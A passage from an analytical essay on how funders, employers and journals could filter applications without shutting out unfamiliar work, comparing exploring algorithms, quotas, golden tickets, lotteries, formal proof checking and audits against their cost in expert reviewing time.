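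Li, Raymond and Bergman trained both algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on about 40,000 later ones:

| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

On these estimates, the exploring algorithm led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the conventional algorithm, but still far more than the recruiters achieved. It also selected many more people from groups that the company had rarely interviewed, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

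The algorithms never chose anyone for a real interview. To estimate how their choices would have done, the researchers gave extra weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those choices. This works less well for the most unusual applicants, because few people like them had been interviewed. The researchers also measured success by whether the company hired the applicant, which is an expert's decision.

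The main benefit of exploring should be faster learning, but neither algorithm showed clear signs of learning during the 16 months of the test. The evidence for faster learning comes from a simulation in which the quality of Black applicants rose steadily until the company would have hired all of them. The exploring algorithm detected the improvement much sooner because the conventional one rarely picked Black applicants.

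The method would be harder to use for research. A company knows within weeks whether an interview led to a job, but the value of a novel paper may not be clear for years. A journal could use referees' verdicts as quicker feedback. But if the referees dislike novelty, an exploring filter would stop sending them unusual papers after they rejected most of the ones it tried. In simulations where one group's quality fell, the exploring algorithm quickly chose fewer candidates from that group. It would do the same if the group's quality hadn't changed but the judges were biased against it.

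### Quotas, golden tickets and lotteries

A reserved quota would keep some places open for unfamiliar items, regardless of how experts had judged earlier ones. This worked well in the bell-curve model but much worse in a test by Li, Raymond and Bergman. When they required the conventional algorithm to choose interviewees in proportion to the ethnic make-up of the applicants, the estimated share hired fell from about 30% to about 10%.

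They think the quota did so badly because the algorithm had to meet it in every batch of 100 applicants. It had to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch, even if the batch had no strong ones or several. A funder that considers a whole year's proposals together would have more freedom to choose the best. The test also concerned ethnicity, which is a weak predictor of whether someone's ideas are novel.

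A quota for novelty would also be easier to exploit. If a funder identified unfamiliar proposals by their reference lists, applicants could qualify by citing a few journals from a distant field. The funder could make this harder by keeping the measure secret, but applicants might reasonably object to hidden criteria.

Some funders let a single reader send a proposal through, so they don't have to measure novelty. This rule, often called a *golden ticket*, can give experts many more weak proposals to read, but if each reader may use only one ticket per round, 20 readers can add at most 20 proposals. The rule helps only if at least one reader recognises good unfamiliar work. At "la Caixa", either reader can reinstate a proposal, but no reinstated proposal won in the first two rounds.

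Partial lotteries don't depend on anyone recognising novelty. The British Academy, for example, has awarded small grants by drawing lots among the applications that reviewers judged good enough. This may be fairer than pretending to distinguish between nearly equal proposals, but it can't help a proposal that never reached those reviewers.

A funder could instead hold a lottery at the first stage. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) found an average correlation of only 0.22 between AI models' scores and experts' scores for 142 Swedish fellowship applications. With scores that weak, it hardly matters which of the proposals near the cut-off go through. A funder with room for 10% of proposals could pass the top 5% and fill the other places by drawing lots among the next 15%. If the scores have a correlation of 0.22 with quality, the average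 quality of the proposals that pass would be only about 0.03 standard deviations lower than if the funder passed the top 10%.

The lottery would barely help unfamiliar work. Suppose an excellent proposal, two standard deviations above average, is scored half a standard deviation too low because it is unfamiliar. It has an 8.5% chance of passing an ordinary cut-off and an 8.6% chance with the lottery. The lottery gives it a chance if it would have just missed the cut-off, but could reject it if it would have just passed. Most of the time, its score is too low to pass the cut-off or enter the lottery.

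To help such a proposal, the draw would have to include everything the first stage rejected. If a funder picked 300 of its 10,000 rejected proposals at random and reviewed them like the rest, each rejected proposal would have a 3% chance of review. That would give any one applicant little protection, but the 300 proposals would also be a proper audit sample.

### Checking correctness instead of promise

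A first stage could also use a test that doesn't depend on how familiar the work is. In mathematics, a program can check a proof line by line if someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean. The program accepts any proof in which every step follows, however strange the proof is.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mathematicians couldn't have read them all quickly, and an editor who judged them by the author's reputation or the style of the abstract would have had little to go on. But about 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proofs that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the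 proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so a mathematician needn't go through those proofs line by line.

A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, and decide whether the result is interesting. Editors could still favor familiar work at that point. But they would be choosing among correct results, so they wouldn't have to reject an unfamiliar argument because they couldn't tell whether it was sound.

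The other 55% or so, about 400 manuscripts, show the danger of making the check compulsory, since a correct paper without a formal proof would fail it. Papers in new areas may be especially likely to lack one, because nobody has yet written the basic definitions in a formal language. A journal could avoid this by promising to read every paper with a checked proof and considering the others as usual.

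Few other fields can check a whole argument this way. A program can rerun a paper's code or recalculate its statistics, and participants in the AAAI-26 pilot thought AI reviews were better than human ones at finding technical errors. These checks could rule out some reasons to doubt an unfamiliar experimental paper, but they can't establish that the experiment measured what the researchers think it did. They are even less useful for a grant proposal, which has no results to check.

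### The cost in expert hours

The strongest practical objection to most of these remedies is that they take experts' time away from better candidates, and that time is already short. Sandström and Thelwall report, citing a personal communication, that reviewers decline nine out of ten requests from UKRI. At that rate, an audit of 300 proposals with one reviewer each would require about 3,000 invitations.

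In the earlier example, the audit found three good proposals. Suppose the funder had sent 1,000 proposals to experts, including the 200 good ones, and the experts had no time for more. To audit 300 rejects, the funder would have to drop 300 of those 1,000. Even if it dropped the lowest-scoring ones and only one in 20 of them was good, it would lose 15 good proposals to find three.

An audit of this kind rescues too few proposals to be worthwhile unless it also leads to a better filter. The example had about 300 good proposals, so raising the filter's recall from 67% to 75% would save about 25 more in every later round. That would outweigh the audit's net loss of 12, provided that the audit showed the funder how to make the improvement. A sample with only three missed proposals might not reveal much about why the filter missed them.

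The objection is stronger against quotas and golden tickets, which use expert time in every round, than against methods that need few extra reviews, such as testing a filter on past decisions or comparing strict and lenient editors. At "la Caixa", a full review involves three experts, so the 65 fruitless reinstatements in the first two rounds required about 195 reviews.

An audit is also easier to justify for a filter that stays in use. A journal that screens manuscripts every week can spread 300 extra reviews over several years and keep benefiting from what it learns. A funder that uses an AI tool for a single call has no later round that could benefit from an audit, so it would do better to test the tool on old proposals first.
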